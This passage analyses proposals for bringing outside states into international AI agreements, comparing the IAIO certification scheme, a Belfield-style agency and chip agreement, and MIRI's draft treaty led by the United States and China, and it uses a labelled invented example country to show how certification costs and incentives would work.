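| US–China channel | None | Incident warnings, not yet working in mid-November | None | Exchange of test methods, under discussion | No warnings for third countries |

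## What designs have been proposed to bring outsiders into an AI agreement?

Several proposals would let a state buy advanced chips, or sell AI products abroad, only if it regulates AI to an agreed standard. No present arrangement combines a safety standard for states with a penalty for staying outside. Such a scheme could plausibly change the behaviour of a country that hosts data centres for foreign customers, but it would have much less influence over the United States and China. The one detailed plan that could restrain both assumes that they have already agreed to lead it.

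### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies. The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, then judge whether each state had put them into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, as they do in aviation. Two of the twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft, which would need licences under the scheme.

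The proposal sketches three kinds of licence that a certified state might have to require:

- A licence for each model whose training uses more than a set amount of compute, for example 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
- A licence for each company that trains such models, which it would get only by showing good security and a record of following the rules.
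- A licence for each data centre above a set size, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. It would have to account for every advanced chip it bought, protect its customers' models from theft, and report customers who trained frontier models.

Members would put pressure on uncertified states by refusing to import their products that involve AI. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to those states, and agree that no member would sell what another had refused to sell. Because members would change only their own laws, the organization might not need a treaty. Trager and colleagues point to ICANN, the private non-profit body that manages the internet's domain names, as one possible model.

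The scheme excludes AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and did not want slow arms control talks to delay civilian rules. But a certified state could still train a dangerous military model, and might move a civilian project under military control to escape the standard.

Trager and colleagues cite civil aviation as evidence that such a system can succeed: accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for part of that improvement, so the figures show only that an industry can be large and safe while states are audited.

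### Making members enforce the rules

A trade bar also hurts the country that imposes it. Suppose a member would lose $200 million a year by refusing AI products from an uncertified state. The pressure might make that state safer, but all members would share the benefit, and this member's share would be worth only $50 million. It would do better to leave the punishment to others. The other members can reason the same way, so perhaps nobody imposes the bar.

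Trager and colleagues suggest that, after a transition period, members should have to enforce the rules to stay certified. A member that kept importing from an uncertified state would lose its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. If that access is worth $1 billion a year and barring the imports costs $200 million, the member is better off barring them. Governments would then enforce by default, and one that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

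The full report treats this condition as an option. But in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the scheme, a commitment to the import bar would be one of the standards for certification, and a commitment to the export bar could be another.

The rule works only if members would exclude one of their own for failing to enforce it. A small member could expect to be excluded. But if a country that buys half of the group's AI exports stopped enforcing the rule, the others would have to give up their largest customer or ignore their own rule. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. They also expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start. Its founders would be promising to restrict trade with countries they could not yet name.

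Much would also depend on the organization's voting rule. Under a consensus rule, as in the export control groups, a single rival could block a state's certificate and a single ally could stop the certificate from being withdrawn. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but powerful states might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. The proposal discusses weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus without choosing among them.

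### How a host state would get certified

Tarvia is an invented country that has no frontier developer but earns $600 million a year from data centres that foreign companies use. Trager and colleagues say only that a state would give the IAIO information on its regulation, so the questionnaire below follows the practice of existing bodies. The figures are invented.

Tarvia's government starts by assessing itself. It reports a licensing law, five licensed data centres with 50,000 chips in total, and a regulator with 12 staff. It admits that the regulator has never inspected a site.

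The auditors visit and compare the licences with chipmakers' sales records. They find another 3,000 chips, unknown to the regulator, on one business park. A single owner has divided the chips among four companies. Each company has 750, so none needs a licence. At the rates of use in the earlier chip-accounting example, the 3,000 chips working together could pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about ten days. The auditors conclude that Tarvia has most of the right laws but does not enforce them.

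Tarvia can close the loophole by counting chips under common ownership together, but it cannot quickly build a staff of experienced inspectors. The IAIO could therefore inspect the data centres at Tarvia's request and lend it experts while it trains its own, though Tarvia would still have to impose any penalties. The ICAO arranged similar help with aviation safety for Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Singapore and the United Kingdom offered free courses. The ICAO later reported that Kyrgyzstan had resolved a significant safety concern.

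Tarvia's government still has to decide whether certification is worth the cost. Better supervision would cost it $30 million a year, and it would lose $90 million from customers who came because nobody inspected. Suppose $420 million of its revenue comes from companies that sell AI in members' markets. If members enforced the bar, they would refuse models trained in an uncertified Tarvia, and those companies would leave. Tarvia would therefore expect to gain from certification if it put the chance of enforcement above about 29 per cent (120 ÷ 420).

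If the members were small markets and only $60 million of Tarvia's revenue depended on them, Tarvia would do better to stay outside even if exclusion were certain. Tarvia could therefore make opposite decisions in the two cases even if the IAIO offered it the same standard and the same help.

If Tarvia refuses, the import bar could affect its business as soon as a customer wants to train another model. A ban on chip exports to Tarvia would hurt more slowly, because the chips already in the country would keep working for several years. Tarvia could use that time to look for customers in other uncertified states.

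### Borrowing from nuclear institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

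The agency would look at companies and data centres directly, whereas the IAIO would mainly look at their regulators. The agency would begin by comparing companies' publications with the law and with independent test results. Later it would try remote checks and, eventually, audits of data centres. The chip agreement would also grow in stages, starting with a registry of numbered chips and then adding records of who holds them, random audits and security features on the chips.

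Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each type of item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if that changed.

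Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, which nobody can guard like uranium. Belfield replies that although the finished model is a file, training it needs large buildings, scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. This is a good answer for training, but it does not help once someone has stolen the file or a developer has published it.

Critics also say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear technology in 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield sees more agreement than the critics do, and expects tests of new models to supply the missing evidence of danger. Tests since then have measured dangerous abilities in some detail, but the United States and China still disagree about who should make the rules.

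The promise of benefits could attract states without a frontier developer. Belfield notes that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA despite its intrusive inspections. But India, Israel and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a treaty with near-universal membership can still leave out important states.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

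The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development rather than license it. MIRI believes that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than people is safe, and that building one could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

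The draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train.

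Its treatment of non-parties is spread over several articles and becomes steadily harsher:

- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making chips.
- Members could gather intelligence about their AI activities and would be encouraged to help one another do so.
- If a state appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members could apply sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware.
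- A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues say members might need to end such rentals too. One reason for a state to join would be to own and use chips without facing these measures.

Members would promise one another not to treat an attack under the third-state rule as aggression, but a non-party would have made no such promise and would keep its protection under the United Nations Charter. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The draft claims a right of self-defence before any attack has happened, a reading of the Charter that many governments reject. The threat of force would also do little to sway a nuclear-armed state that could strike back.

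The draft proposes a gentler solution for Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips but which China would not accept as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Unlike adherents of the Missile Technology Control Regime, Taiwan would be making a promise that others could check.

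Scher and colleagues' draft agreement makes the United States and China its first leaders, so it does not show how to bring them in. They also explain why neither country would pause alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did.

They concede that the political will did not exist in mid-2025, and outline a slower route that starts with joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The planned US–China incident channel would fit among these early steps. The two governments have announced nothing close to joint inspectors with a veto over training.

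### Coalitions without one or both leaders

Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily secured sites. If frontier training comes to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, few allies could pay for it alone, so they would have a strong reason to accept the partnership's security rules. China would not have that reason, and the plan leaves agreements with adversaries until its last stage, when they might already have built a rival project.

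Middle powers could also begin without waiting for the United States or China. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring an agreement that starts with a small group of states, which could move faster and might push a wider group to agree. A coalition of middle powers would have some control over the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies and perhaps one other dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

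Withholding these goods would slow the supply of new chips but would not affect those already in use. The coalition's own exporters would also lose money. The United States could retaliate, and many middle powers depend on it for their defence. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over their sale. Such a coalition might get American and Chinese companies to accept independent tests, but it would probably not get either government to stop a training run.

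Members of any of these groups would need a rule for open-weight models, because border officials cannot stop a download. Members could ban cloud companies from hosting models from uncertified states, and businesses from building products on them. They could easily identify an unmodified copy by comparing it with the published weights, but would find it harder to recognise one that somebody had trained further.

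Most of the burden would fall on users in the member countries, since a developer earns little directly from free downloads. Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on a Chinese open-weight model, would have to start again. A less disruptive rule would admit a model from an uncertified state once a member's institute had tested it. This would give the developer a reason to cooperate, but it would also weaken its government's incentive to change the law.

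| Design | Outsiders it could move | Evidence it needs | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Host states, and developers' states that sell to members | Laws, audits of regulators, the origin of AI in products | Uncertified exporters and members' importers |
| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | States that depend on imported chips | Chip registry, audits of companies and data centres | Chip sellers, data centres and the states that fund the agency |
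| US–China agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Most other states, once both leaders have joined | Chip inventories, permanent monitoring, intelligence | The two leaders pay for the organization; AI companies give up larger models |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Allies that cannot afford frontier training | Security checks at shared sites | Taxpayers and companies in the partner states |
| Middle-power coalition | Companies that need its markets, and their governments only slightly | Tests of released models, records of equipment sales | Its own exporters and consumers, especially if others retaliate |
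| Open-weight rule | Developers that want foreign businesses to use their models | Tests, and a way to identify modified copies | Members' own users |

### Objections to certifying states

Customs officers cannot detect the use of AI in most products. They could identify a foreign chatbot, but they could not tell that an engineer had used one to help design a car door. Trager and colleagues compare the problem with certifying timber, where certified and uncertified wood look alike, so inspectors have to follow each batch from the forest. They mention techniques for marking digital files, but admit that software is harder to control than physical goods.

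Members could require importers to declare which models they used, with penalties for false statements. This might work for large companies that keep good records. It would be more realistic to bar only models, AI services and devices that run a model, and not goods designed with AI. This narrower bar would penalize outsiders less but be easier to defend under trade law.

The spread of chips and better methods is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 1,000-chip limit for licensing data centres would have to fall to about 110 after two years and 37 after three to cover the same abilities. They think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

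Trager and colleagues would adjust the thresholds as methods improve, which keeps the rule up to date but means supervising ever smaller sites. MIRI would restrict the research that makes training cheaper. That deals with the cause, but governments would have to monitor thousands of researchers, and a small team with ordinary computers might escape notice. A certification scheme could more easily concentrate on the newest and most powerful models, which still need large sites, but it would lose control of older abilities. The group would have to prepare for the misuse of those abilities by other means.

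A powerful member could also use certification to hold back a rival. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because exporting states already apply other tests. China could therefore meet every safety standard and still get no American chips, which leaves it little reason to let auditors inspect its regulator. Z.ai made safety promises in Seoul and was still put on the American export blacklist.

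The proposal includes a board of frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society, which is meant to limit political use of the audits. A balanced board could make the audits fairer, but it could not decide which countries the United States supplies with chips. Members could at least guarantee that a certified state's companies may sell AI in their markets, which would give Chinese developers a definite benefit, and negotiate chip supply separately. Some governments would still want a security exception, and a broad one would make the guarantee worthless.

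Auditors might learn secrets that help a competitor or a hostile state. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. The IAIO would guard against this mainly by leaving the supervision of advanced companies to their own governments. For example, if an American developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, its national regulator might know the method while the IAIO did not.

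The IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good standards. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's rules for handling national intelligence, such as briefing the director general privately and limiting access to a few staff. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining its technical basis, though other governments would be less likely to follow it. Because of these protections, the IAIO would know least about what happens inside the leading developers, so its certificate would be weakest for the states where certification matters most.

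Finally, audits may be too slow, since an AI developer can release several generations of models during one six-year cycle of the Financial Action Task Force. The IAIO would partly avoid this problem by certifying a regulator, which changes more slowly than the models it supervises. The ICAO can also demand information from a state between audits.

Scher and colleagues propose much shorter deadlines. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days, answer another member's concern within five days, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of an approved request. The head of the organization could change a compute threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. These deadlines suit AI better, but they require a standing force of inspectors and leave governments little time to correct a mistake.

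The IAIO could compromise by issuing certificates that expire after, say, two years, or sooner if a state opens a very large data centre or hides a serious incident. A government that delayed its next audit would then lose access to members' markets without a vote to penalize it. The organization would need enough auditors to finish audits on time, or states that had done nothing wrong would lose their certificates while waiting.
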